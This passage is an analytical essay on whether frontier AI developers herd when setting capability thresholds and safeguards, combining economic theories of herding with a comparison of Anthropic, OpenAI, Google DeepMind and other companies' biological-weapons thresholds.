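# Herding in how frontier AI developers set capability thresholds and safeguards

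## Capability thresholds, safeguards and the meaning of herding

A frontier safety framework is a company's published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable AI models. Its core is a list of capability thresholds, each describing what a model must be able to do to count as dangerous. Each threshold comes with safeguards that the company must have in place once a model reaches it: filters on the model's answers, limits on who may use it, monitoring, and protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

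Companies write these rules themselves, and outsiders cannot easily tell how they choose the thresholds. A company might work out the risk and set the threshold where the risk becomes unacceptable. It might also read its rivals' rules and choose a similar threshold. Economists call it herding when people follow one another's choices rather than their own information.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve developers that had published a safety framework as of December 2025. Nine of them set capability thresholds: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The other three, Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA, do not.

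The three most important frameworks come from the companies with the strongest models, and each uses its own labels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives its thresholds plain names, such as "non-novel chemical/biological weapons production", and keeps the older label "AI Safety Level" (ASL) only for the protections around existing models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for each kind of risk. High covers abilities that significantly expand existing routes to severe harm, and Critical covers abilities that create unprecedented ones. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses Critical Capability Levels and, since April 2026, a lower tier of Tracked Capability Levels for harm that would be significant but not severe.

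### From a threat to a safeguard

One danger is that someone with basic scientific training and no special resources asks an AI model for help making and releasing a known pathogen.

That story is the beginning of a threat model, which is an account of who does the harm, by what steps, and how the AI model contributes. OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible causal path to the harm and some way to measure the relevant ability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI judges that biological weapons meet these criteria, and it describes the risk as more frequent terror attacks by non-state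 groups using known agents.

Developers derive a capability threshold from a threat model. Google DeepMind explains this step most clearly. It analyses the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then looks for the minimal set of abilities a model would need to help someone cause that harm. For the amateur with the pathogen, OpenAI's High threshold is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice in creating a known biological threat. Counterfactual assistance, usually called uplift, is help the person could not have got otherwise. Measuring uplift always requires a baseline. OpenAI uses unlimited access to the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI.

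Next the company has to find out whether its model has reached the threshold. It can't run the attack, so it uses substitute tests. According to METR, Anthropic tested its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet by measuring how much it helped novices, checking whether it could automate parts of acquiring a pathogen, and running a public benchmark of laboratory biology. Google DeepMind adds an alert threshold below each critical level, to warn that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. These results don't directly show whether a model is dangerous or safe, so somebody has to judge, and Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

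If a model crosses a threshold, its developer must have the corresponding safeguards in place. OpenAI will not release a model that is High in biology until its protections against misuse meet a set standard, and the security around the weights must meet one too. A Critical model is one that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new pathogen or could carry out the whole laboratory process without a human. For such a model, OpenAI's policy is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's protections for the amateur case include classifiers (separate programs that screen questions and answers), exemptions for trusted users, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around the classifiers.

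Google DeepMind recommends Security Level 2+ for the weights of such a model, which protects against insiders and well-resourced criminals but not against the strongest states. It reasons that a leak would do great damage, because some of these weapons are hard to defend against, but that the amateurs who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be skilled at stealing it. Outsiders can disagree with this argument, but it does at least base the safeguard on the threat.

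### What an independent risk analysis would look like

An independent risk analysis derives the threshold from the company's own threat model and estimates of likelihood and harm, and from a stated level of acceptable risk. The small example below uses fictional numbers.

A company estimates that 200 people a year have the basic training and would seriously try to release a pathogen. Without AI, each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding in a given year. A success would kill 10,000 people. Expected deaths without the model are then

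200 × 1/100,000 × 10,000 = 20 a year.

The company has a new model that, with no safeguards, would raise each person's chance to 1 in 10,000:

200 × 1/10,000 × 10,000 = 200 a year.

So the model adds 180 expected deaths a year, while the company decided beforehand to allow no more than 20. Dividing 20 by 200 × 10,000 gives the largest rise it can allow in an attacker's chance of success, which is 1 in 100,000. The chance can therefore rise from 1 in 100,000 to at most 2 in 100,000, so the company's threshold for a dangerous model is one that more than doubles a novice's chance of success. This model exceeds the threshold because it multiplies that chance by ten.

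By the same calculation, the company's safeguards must deny the model's help to eight in nine attackers (about 89%) to cut the added deaths from 180 to 20. Attackers who trick the filters or get a stolen copy count as having received help.

They also give evaluators a specific effect to look for. Suppose the attack has five steps, all of which must succeed, and the model helps equally with each. Then a 15% relative increase in each step's chance of success is enough to double the overall chance, since 1.15 to the fifth power is about 2. A trial with a few dozen volunteers could easily miss an effect that small.

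A second company, just as careful, might estimate that there are 20 such attackers rather than 200. It could then allow a rise of 1 in 10,000 in the chance of success, so its threshold would be an elevenfold increase, and the model that needed heavy safeguards under the first company's estimate would need none. Nobody has a good count of would-be bioterrorists, so a tenfold disagreement is plausible. Companies that did these calculations independently should therefore arrive at quite different thresholds.

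But they could do so without anyone noticing, because a phrase like "significantly help" can describe either a doubling or an elevenfold increase. Similar wording is therefore weaker evidence of similar thresholds than it looks.

Companies' published documents rarely include this arithmetic. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card on AI companies, criticises their frameworks for sometimes lacking quantitative thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's own models, grades its claims about misaligned AI with terms such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely". This is defensible, because a number can mislead more than a word when the inputs are guesses, and Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. But outsiders then can't check whether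 a company based its threshold on its own estimates or got it from somewhere else.

The estimate of added deaths also depends on the baseline. If a rival already offers an unguarded model that gives attackers the same tenfold help, the company's own release adds no deaths. Marginal risk is the risk that one developer's release adds, given what other developers' models already make possible. Two companies with equally dangerous models can each truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, even though attackers using those models still cause 180 extra deaths a year.

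### Five explanations of likeness

Convergence means growing likeness between companies' thresholds or safeguards, whatever the cause. Herding is the kind of convergence that arises because companies give more weight to one another's choices than to their own evidence. In the example, the company that believes there are 20 attackers would be herding if its own calculations supported an elevenfold threshold but it chose "double" because its rival had. Herding could equally make a company's threshold laxer. It needn't involve laziness, and there are formal models of why sensible people do it.

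The companies read each other's documents. OpenAI notes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework partly informed its five criteria. Google DeepMind lists Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents in its first footnote. Anthropic (2026), in the public log of changes to its policy, says its goal is to offer an example that others might draw on. But if a company finds in a rival's threat model a path to harm it had missed, and revises its own estimate, it is learning rather than herding, because its threshold still rests on evidence.

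Similarities between companies' frameworks can also have a common cause, such as shared laws, guidance or evidence. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes their thresholds. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories for measurable risk tiers, defined by what a model can do. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), based mainly on that code, is a ready-made text that any company may copy for free. Companies can also all read the same published studies of biological risk. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. This timing is what one would expect if law were the common cause.

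GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from an AI governance research centre, notes that the early company frameworks served as a foundation for the Californian law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. One company's choice can therefore reach its rivals through a statute. The rivals are then obeying the law rather than herding, but any mistake in the original choice still affects them.

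Companies could also agree explicitly on a level, through an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum or in a pledge to governments like the one they made at the Seoul summit in 2024. This differs from each company quietly watching the others, because the companies would know what they had agreed, they could pool their evidence first, and outsiders could hold them to the agreement.

Another possible explanation is that the models themselves are alike, since companies train them by similar methods on similar data. If two companies' models become able to coach a novice through the same laboratory procedure at about the same time, both companies will switch on their biology safeguards at about the same time, even if neither looked at what the other was doing. Similarity between models explains why thresholds are crossed simultaneously much better than it explains why the thresholds are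 similar. It may still influence the thresholds somewhat, since companies have little reason to write detailed rules for abilities that no model is close to having.

The remaining possibility is that a company fits its threshold to what its own models and safeguards can already meet. In the example, suppose the company's filters stop 60% of attackers, which leaves 72 added deaths a year, and the company then announces that the acceptable number is 75. Its arithmetic is correct, and on paper the result is indistinguishable from an independent risk analysis. If several companies with similar filters do this because they want to release a product, their thresholds will converge even without copying.

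It is hard to say how much herding occurs. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated the measures it expects to achieve regardless of what others do from the stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to on its own. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is probably partly candour about a real dilemma and partly an admission that feasibility now shapes its promises.

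OpenAI's record is mixed too. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising its framework after a model called Astra came close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. That looks like fitting, but if OpenAI wanted to move the threshold to spare Astra, it did not do so in time. Two weeks after Constantin's report, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* that Astra had crossed the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

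### Why the cause matters

Suppose the true number of attackers is 200, and the first company to publish a framework guessed 20. If the other companies make their own estimates, some will be closer to 200. Those companies will put safeguards on models that the first company would have released without them, and the disagreement will be a sign that some estimates are wrong. If the other companies copy the first one instead, there will be no disagreement, and a dozen frameworks will seem to confirm a guess that only one company made.

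When safeguards vary between developers, an attacker can choose the most loosely guarded model, so variety alone does not provide protection. Google DeepMind similarly expects its security levels to be effective only if the entire field applies them. There is therefore a real case for companies converging on the same practices, provided those practices are good.

The typical company could also improve its rules a great deal by copying its peers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored the frameworks of twelve developers, calculates that a company adopting every leading practice already in use among them would score 54%, three times the median. However, that score covers only the written frameworks, and a company can earn it with a threshold in the wrong place. Copying a rival's way of running a trial with novices spreads a useful method, but a company that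 copies the rival's conclusion about how much uplift is too much also adopts its guess about the number of attackers, usually without anyone having seen that guess.

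## What theories of herding predict, and how herding is tested

A company can have good reasons to match a rival's threshold even when its own evidence supports a different one. It may think the rival knows something it doesn't, fear looking incompetent if it chooses differently, risk losing customers by being the only careful company, or have no better idea. Each motive should produce somewhat different evidence, so this section considers them separately before looking at what developers have done.

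### Information cascades

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants. Everyone starts out believing there is a 51% chance that restaurant A is the better one. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A arrives first and goes to A. The second person infers the first person's tip from that choice. It cancels out her own tip, so she falls back on the 51% and goes to A too. She would have chosen A whatever her tip, so her choice reveals nothing about it, and the third person is in the same position as she was. All 100 people reason correctly, yet they all end up in a restaurant that is almost certainly the worse one.

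Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch independently arrived at the same idea in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). In an informational cascade, a person's private information no longer affects what they do.

Suppose companies publish their frameworks one after another, and each must choose a strict threshold or a lenient one. The same choice is right for every company, and strict and lenient are equally likely to be right at the outset. Each company runs its own study, which points to the right choice 70% of the time. Each company sees what earlier companies chose, but not their studies. Assume that strict is right (the calculation for lenient is the same).

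Alder, a fictional company, goes first. It has only its own study, so it chooses strict with a probability of 70%.

Birch goes next and can infer Alder's result from Alder's choice. If Birch's study agrees, it makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two studies cancel out and Birch flips a coin. The possible outcomes after two companies are:

- both strict: 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × ½) = 0.595
- both lenient: 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × ½) = 0.195
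- one of each: 1 − 0.595 − 0.195 = 0.21

Now suppose that Alder and Birch both chose strict, and that the next company, Cedar, has a study that favours lenient. Alder's study must have favoured strict, which cancels Cedar's. Birch's choice is still some evidence for strict, because after Alder's choice Birch had an 85% chance of choosing strict if strict was right and a 65% chance if it was wrong. So Cedar puts the probability that strict is right at 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.65), or 57%, and chooses strict despite its own study. Cedar would have chosen strict whatever its study had found, so later companies learn nothing from its choice and also choose strict whatever their own studies find.

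If Alder and Birch disagree, their choices cancel out and Cedar starts afresh. The chance that this keeps happening shrinks quickly. After eight companies it is 0.21 to the fourth power, about 0.2%. Nearly every sequence therefore ends in a cascade, and the share that end in the wrong one is

0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595) ≈ 0.247.

About 25% of sequences settle on the wrong threshold. A company that ignored the others would be wrong 30% of the time, so watching them helps only slightly.

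Compare this with eleven companies that publish their studies and go with the majority. They choose wrongly only if at least six of the eleven studies are wrong. Adding up the chances of exactly six, seven, eight, and nine or more wrong studies gives

0.0566 + 0.0173 + 0.0037 + 0.0006 ≈ 0.078.

(The chance of exactly six, for instance, is 462 × 0.3⁶ × 0.7⁵, where 462 is the number of ways to pick six studies out of eleven.) Pooling the evidence cuts the error rate to about 8%. The companies have the same eleven studies in both cases, but the cascade usually uses only two or three.

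Because a cascade rests on so little evidence, a single public finding can break it. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that even a finding slightly weaker than a private study can be enough to make the next company consult its own evidence again. They also calculated that, without public information, a line of 1,000 people whose private signals are right 75% of the time ends up in the correct cascade 81% of the time. An average of one public release of information over the whole line raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%.

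If the best-informed company goes first, all the others copy it immediately, even when its advantage is tiny. The later companies would do better if the leader were slightly less well informed than they are, because Birch would then rely on its own study and Cedar could learn from two studies.

Cascades depend on choices that conceal the reasons behind them. Banerjee notes that if people can pick any point on a scale, and each picks their best guess, later people can work out what earlier ones knew, and the guesses converge on the truth. A threshold such as "significantly help a novice" conceals much of what its developer knew. Other developers could recover most of that information from a threshold such as "at most double a novice's chance of success", if it were published with the estimates behind it. But developers already publish some of their threat models and test results, and they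 revise their frameworks, whereas the companies in the model choose once. Both facts probably make a lasting mistake less likely than 25%.

### Cascades in the laboratory

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt reported the best-known experiment in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). They chose one of two urns at random without telling the participants which. One urn held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and the other held one marked *a* and two marked *b*. Participants in groups of six took turns drawing a ball in private, which gave each a signal that was right two times in three, and then guessing the urn aloud. Later participants heard the earlier guesses, and correct guesses earned money. Cascades formed in roughly seven in ten of the rounds where early guesses made one possible.

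Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the experiment and added a version that rewarded people for conforming. This version was meant to represent proceedings in which people have an incentive to write reports that match other people's, which describes companies writing safety frameworks fairly well. They also observed substantial cascades. Spiwoks, Bizer and Hein (2005), in *Informational Cascades in the Laboratory*, ran a larger repetition and found that fewer than 10% of the 227 participants could make the necessary deductions, so at least some apparent cascades may come from people following the crowd without working anything out.

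In 2010, Georg Weizsäcker pooled 13 cascade experiments to test whether people follow others when they should. When participants were more likely to be right if they contradicted their own private signal, they did so only 44% of the time. The average participant went against the signal only when the chance that it was wrong reached 68%, although anything above 50% should have been enough.

Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, think these figures exaggerate the problem. Participants knew how reliable their signals were because they knew what was in the urns, but Weizsäcker's method estimated that reliability from the draws that happened to occur, which added noise. When they applied the method to simulated players who understood the available information perfectly and made only random slips, even these players seemed biased towards their own signals.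 Using the true reliabilities and 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people, the researchers found that participants followed others 60% of the time when they should have, and that the tipping point was 61%. Participants earned 87% of what they could have in those situations, compared with 93% when their own signal was the better guide.

The correction seems methodologically right to me. The dispute is only about the size of the effect, since people trust their own information too much in both analyses. If developers resemble these participants, cascades among them should be rarer and easier to break than the theory implies. But developers may differ, because participants guessing which urn was used have no rivals, investors or reputation to worry about.

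### Reputational herding

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argue that managers who care about their reputations may copy other managers' investments and ignore substantial information of their own. This is bad for society but can be rational for the manager, because competent people tend to see the same truth while incompetent people see noise. Disagreeing with a colleague therefore raises the suspicion that one of them is incompetent.

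*Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) sets out a simple two-manager version, which also works for Alder and Birch. Suppose half of all safety teams are competent. A competent team's study is right 70% of the time, and two competent teams always get the same result. An incompetent team's study is no better than a coin flip. Nobody, including the teams themselves, knows which teams are competent. Regulators, investors and journalists judge them by what they choose and what later turns out to be right.

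Alder has chosen lenient, and Birch's study favours strict. If the audience assumes that Birch's choice reflects its study, it will afterwards put the probability that Birch is competent at:

| | Strict proves right | Lenient proves right |
|---|---|---|
| Birch chooses strict, alone | 47% | 20% |
| Birch chooses lenient, like Alder | 53% | 64% |

Birch's rating is higher if it is wrong along with Alder (53%) than if it is right alone (47%). Since the two studies cancel out, Birch thinks both columns are equally likely, so it can expect a rating of 33% if it follows its own evidence and 58% if it copies Alder. A shrewd audience would realise that Birch would copy Alder whatever its evidence showed, and so would learn nothing from its choice. Birch's rating would then stay at the original 50%, which is still better than 33%.

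With AI thresholds, the audience may never find out which choice was right. If it doesn't, the audience rates Birch at 33% for disagreeing and 60% for agreeing, so Birch is still under pressure to conform.

Scharfstein and Stein believed that reputational herding occurs only if competent people's errors are correlated. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that this correlation generally isn't necessary. In the symmetric version of the model, independent signals remove the herding only if both options start out exactly equally likely to be right. If opinion leans even slightly towards investing and the first manager invests, the second will copy. So developers could herd for reputational reasons even if their safety teams hadn't read the same studies.

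### Competition

A company can also follow a rival without changing its view of the risk, because the rival's lax approach makes its own caution more expensive. Economists call this a payoff externality, meaning that one company's choice changes what another earns.

Suppose Alder, Birch, Cedar and a fourth company, Dogwood, all have strict thresholds. Strictness saves each company $25 million a year by preventing accidents and lawsuits. It costs each one $10 million a year in delays if all four are strict, but $40 million if any rival is lenient, because customers leave for the lenient company. While all four are strict, Alder, Birch and Cedar have no reason to change. Then Dogwood runs short of money and loosens its threshold. Strictness now costs the other three more than it saves them, so they loosen their thresholds too.

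If Dogwood later tightens, no other company follows. Alder still has two lenient rivals, so strictness would still cost it $40 million. Reversing the loosening would take all four companies acting together, or a law, even though one company was enough to start it.

This example assumes that customers always prefer the less guarded product. Some don't, and a hospital or bank might pay extra for a careful supplier, which would weaken or even reverse the effect. The example still shows why competition needs a different remedy from a cascade. Better evidence about the danger won't help if all four companies already believe in it and are loosening their safeguards anyway. Bikhchandani and colleagues similarly distinguish conformity based on payoffs, which becomes more stable as more people join, from a cascade, which stays as fragile as when it began.

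### Imitation under uncertainty

The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked in 1983 why organisations in the same field grow so alike. Stanford GSB's *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* recounts that Powell was interested to see colourfully dressed students rush into the bathrooms before job interviews and come out in muted business clothes.

DiMaggio and Powell's *The Iron Cage Revisited* distinguishes three pressures on organisations. Coercive pressure comes from governments and other powerful organisations. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members have similar training and carry the same ideas between employers. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. When an organisation has unclear goals or doesn't understand its own technology well, it models itself on one that seems successful or legitimate.

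Only mimetic copying is clearly herding as defined here. Coercion is a common cause, meaning an outside pressure that companies share, and professional norms could be either herding or a common cause, depending on whether the profession has evidence for them. Mimetic copying also differs from a cascade, because the copier needn't infer anything about the leader's evidence. It may just want to look like a responsible company. It will then tend to copy what is visible, such as vocabulary, numbered levels and committee structures, and it will copy most where it understands least. Among AI developers, that would mean closer copying in thresholds for misaligned AI than in thresholds for chemical weapons, which governments and scientists have known a great deal about for a century.

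The theory's weakness is that almost any similarity between two organisations fits at least one of the three pressures, so it is hard to imagine evidence that would rule out all three.

### What each mechanism should leave behind

| Mechanism | Whom companies follow | What becomes alike | Loosening and tightening | Response to a rival's move without new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information cascade | Early movers, especially well-informed ones | The broad choice, such as strict or lenient | Both can spread | Strong for the first few moves, then none |
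| Reputation | Whoever has already taken a public position | Whatever the audience can see and compare | Depends on which lone mistake the audience punishes more | Companies move to avoid standing alone |
| Competition | Rivals for the same customers, especially lenient ones | Costly safeguards and release delays | Loosening spreads more easily | Strong if the move threatens sales |
| Imitation under uncertainty | Prestigious companies | Wording and structure, most of all for poorly understood risks | Both, if the leader does it | Copying even of parts that don't suit the copier |

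Clustering is the least useful of these signs, because every herding mechanism would produce it, and so would a common cause. A lopsided pattern of loosening is more informative, but it could also arise without herding. If several companies' models outgrow their safeguards in the same year, each company might loosen its rules independently.

A strong public finding that contradicts the prevailing threshold would best distinguish a cascade from competitive pressure. Cascade theory predicts that companies would abandon the threshold quickly and more or less together, while the competitive pressure explanation predicts that they would agree with the finding but keep the threshold.

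### The reflection problem

The economist Charles Manski explained in 1993 why it is so hard to detect imitation from behaviour alone. Someone who sees a person and a mirror image move together, but knows nothing about mirrors, can't tell whether the image causes the person's movements or reflects them, however long they watch. Manski called this the reflection problem.

He distinguished three reasons why members of a group behave alike. They may respond to one another's behaviour, which includes herding. They may respond to one another's characteristics, as when a company tightens its security because its neighbours' valuable models attract spies. Or they may already be similar or face the same circumstances.

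A little algebra shows the difficulty. Suppose each company's strictness equals *c* times the public evidence of danger, plus *b* times the average strictness of the group. Write *E* for the evidence and *S* for the average strictness. Averaging over all the companies gives

S = cE + bS, and therefore S = cE / (1 − b).

If a new study raises *E* by one unit and average strictness rises by 6 points, the companies may be ignoring one another (*b* = 0) and each responding to the study by 6 points. Or each might have moved only 3 points alone, and imitation (*b* = 0.5) doubled the effect. Both accounts fit the data perfectly, so collecting more averages of the same kind cannot show which is right.

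An event that affects one company and leaves the others' evidence unchanged would separate herding from a response to a common cause. If a court order forced Alder alone to tighten its threshold, and Birch then tightened as well, the order is unlikely to be a common cause of both changes. Such events are rare in AI. A break-in at one company doesn't qualify, because it also gives the other companies news about how attackers work, and they would have reason to respond to that news. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) reviews how well existing studies had identified herding among investors, where the same problem arises because investors read the same news.

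### Lead-lag tests

The timing of changes can partly resolve this problem. In a lead-lag test, a researcher checks whether one company's changes help predict another's later changes, beyond what the second company's own history predicts. If Birch repeatedly tightens a few months after Alder, and Alder never tightens after Birch, that suggests Birch is following Alder.

If one developer, Alder, publishes a capability threshold and another, Birch, later publishes a similar one, the order doesn't prove that Birch followed Alder. Alder may react faster to the same news. Birch may have decided first and published later, or both may be preparing for a legal deadline that Alder happened to meet early. Alder could even be the follower, if it learned of Birch's plans privately and published first.

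There is also very little data. Suppose Alder and Birch have both changed the same rule on five occasions, and one of them went first every time. If a coin flip decided who went first, this would still happen once in 16 times. Researchers usually take a pattern seriously only if chance would produce it at most once in 20 times, and few pairs of developers have changed the same rule even five times. Reading the texts can partly make up for the lack of data. If Birch adopts an odd phrase or an arbitrary number that Alder used first, it is much harder to believe that they arrived at it separately.

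### Testing forecasts against outcomes

*Who Herds?* (2006), by Dan Bernhardt, Murillo Campello and Edward Kutsoati, tests whether stock analysts herd when they forecast companies' earnings. The test uses the direction of the analysts' errors, so it doesn't depend on how similar their forecasts are.

Suppose the consensus forecast is 10 and an analyst privately believes that earnings are as likely to be above 12 as below it. An honest analyst publishes 12, and earnings come in higher half the time. An analyst who herds publishes a number closer to the consensus, such as 11, so earnings come in above the forecast more than half the time. When a herding analyst forecasts below the consensus, earnings come in below the forecast more than half the time. Researchers therefore count how often earnings are higher than an above-consensus forecast or lower than a below-consensus one. A share of about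 half indicates honesty, a larger share indicates herding, and a smaller share indicates that analysts exaggerate their differences from the consensus.

The test still works when analysts share information, because an honest forecast should be too high as often as it is too low, however many other analysts have read the same report. Shared surprises also mostly cancel out, because the test averages results for forecasts above and below the consensus. An unexpectedly good year makes the forecasts above look too close to the consensus and the forecasts below look too far from it. When Bernhardt and colleagues applied the test, they found that analysts did the opposite of herding and overshot the consensus in the direction of their private information.

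This would be an excellent test for AI developers, but there are no outcomes to compare their decisions with. Earnings forecasts can be checked against a published figure within months. If Birch decides that a model becomes too dangerous once it doubles a novice's chance of making a biological weapon, no later figure will show that the right answer was 1.5 times or 11 times.

Waiting for attacks wouldn't help much either. In the earlier example, 200 would-be attackers each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of success per year, which amounts to one successful attack in 500 years. If a model doubled that chance, there would be one in 250 years. The probability of a decade without a successful attack would then be 98% without the model and 96% with it, so such a decade would be almost no evidence of whether the threshold was right. Safeguards make the threshold even harder to test, because a company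 that restricts a dangerous model prevents the attack that would have shown how dangerous it was.

Researchers can check some of developers' predictions against outcomes. A company may forecast when its models will reach a threshold, or how much they will help novices in a trial. With enough such forecasts, researchers could use the test to learn whether companies herd in predicting what models can do. The test would not cover judgements about how much danger to accept, because no later measurement can show whether they were right. Banks and credit rating agencies are easier to study in this respect because borrowers eventually either repay or default.

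## How alike the published thresholds are

The text of the companies' frameworks is the main evidence of how far they agree. The frameworks have very similar layouts, and their wording on biological weapons is also similar. They differ much more in how capable a model must be to cross a threshold and in what its developer must then do.

Anthropic's current version dates from July 2026, Google DeepMind's from April 2026 and OpenAI's from April 2025. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company planned to revise its version, but the October and early November posts on its *Safety* news page do not include a new one. METR collected the wordings below for Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the smaller developers in December 2025, and some of these companies may have revised them since.

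### Layout

METR counted how many of the twelve frameworks in its survey contain each of nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Accountability arrangements | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| A schedule for testing | 9 |
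| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that draws out a model's full abilities | 7 |

The elements that every company includes also constrain it the least, because almost any filter, committee or review date satisfies them. The two rarest elements are more demanding. Halting development is expensive, and thorough testing makes a company more likely to find that a model has crossed a threshold. Protecting the weights is an exception, since it is expensive but nearly every company includes it, though the weights are also the company's most valuable property. METR recorded only whether each element was present, so a strict rule counts the same as a vague one.

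The frameworks also cover much the same dangers. According to METR's list, eleven of the twelve companies mention biological or chemical weapons. But only six treat automated AI research as a danger in its own right: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and the coding start-up Magic.

### Biological and chemical weapons

The table shows each company's main threshold for people without expert training. Several companies extend it beyond chemical and biological weapons to radiological and nuclear ones, and call all four kinds CBRN.

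| Developer | Whom the model helps | Baseline | Harm | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | None in the threshold's wording | Weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections |
| OpenAI (High) | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | Known biological or chemical threats | Meet its High standard for security, and for misuse safeguards before release |
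| Google DeepMind | People or groups with low to medium resources | No generative AI | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Reach Security Level 2+ or judge its security adequate, and judge the remaining risk acceptable before release |
| Meta | Small cells with low or moderate skill | Public research and tools | Known medium-impact weapons | Stop development if a model reaches the critical level and Meta cannot mitigate the risk |
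| Microsoft (High) | People with medium skill, such as a science education | Public information, for its Low level | A known CBRN threat | Decide on mitigations and release in light of the rating |
| Amazon | People who are not experts in the subject | Other public research or tools | A CBRN weapon that the person can reliably produce and deploy | Apply "appropriate safeguards" |
| xAI | Not specified | None | Not specified | Keep the model from answering 1 in 20 or more restricted questions |

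The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) compares these thresholds at six companies that belong to the Forum, an industry body. It reports that most are slight variations on one threshold, the point at which a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise obtain, produce or use a biological threat, compared with other available resources. The Forum calls this "non-expert uplift" and describes it as an emerging consensus among companies and biosafety experts.

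The Forum is right about the wording, although it has an interest in showing that its members agree. Its side-by-side list includes only thresholds on which there was "key consensus". The Forum also acknowledges what the companies have left open. All six required the help to be "significant", "meaningful" or "material", but each must judge for itself how much help that is. They had not settled on a baseline. They fully agreed only that it was important to measure help to low-skilled people, and some also set thresholds for help to experts.

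Developers differ even on who counts as low-skilled. Anthropic describes someone with an undergraduate science degree as having a "basic" background, while Microsoft considers that person "medium" skill. Microsoft rates a model High if it helps this person, and Critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for people with low skill. OpenAI has no higher rating for a model that helps unskilled people, because its Critical level concerns experts and fully automated laboratory work.

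Google DeepMind rewrote its threshold after the Forum's comparison, and the threshold now refers to additional expected harm. Expected harm depends on how many people would attempt an attack. Two companies that disagreed about that number, like those in the earlier example, could therefore get the same test results for the same model and still disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold. OpenAI's wording covers only what the model enables a novice to do, so the number of attackers makes no difference.

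The companies also disagree about how much harm counts as severe, and OpenAI has published two different thresholds. Its *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In May 2026 OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy Californian and European law. Its middle tier for biological weapons repeats the *Preparedness Framework*'s High threshold almost word for word, but it covers any incident that kills more than 50 people or destroys $1 billion of property. A poisoning that killed 300 people would therefore count as severe under the second framework but not the first.

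For new weapons, Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace a specialist whose expertise perhaps hundreds of people in the world have, and if the resulting weapon could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. OpenAI imagines a single expert and a threat comparable to the pathogens American health authorities rank as most dangerous. A model could cross either threshold first, depending on whether it is better at helping individuals or filling a gap in a team.

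The consequences are easier to compare. OpenAI would halt development, as described earlier. Anthropic would extend its existing protections to more uses and advise policymakers on detecting such threats. It includes much stronger security only in its recommendations for the whole industry.

Stated safeguards also differ in how easily an outsider could check them. Anthropic sets a minimum by promising filters at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers". OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. As the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out, OpenAI generally doesn't specify how sure it must be that these safeguards work, which makes the promise weak.

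### Two similar thresholds with different demands

OpenAI's High threshold and Amazon's threshold look like paraphrases of each other, but they use different baselines. OpenAI's refers to "meaningful counterfactual assistance" for a novice, and Amazon's to "material uplift" for a non-expert. OpenAI compares the model with the tools of 2021, while Amazon compares it with other publicly available research and tools. Amazon also requires that the person be able to "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon.

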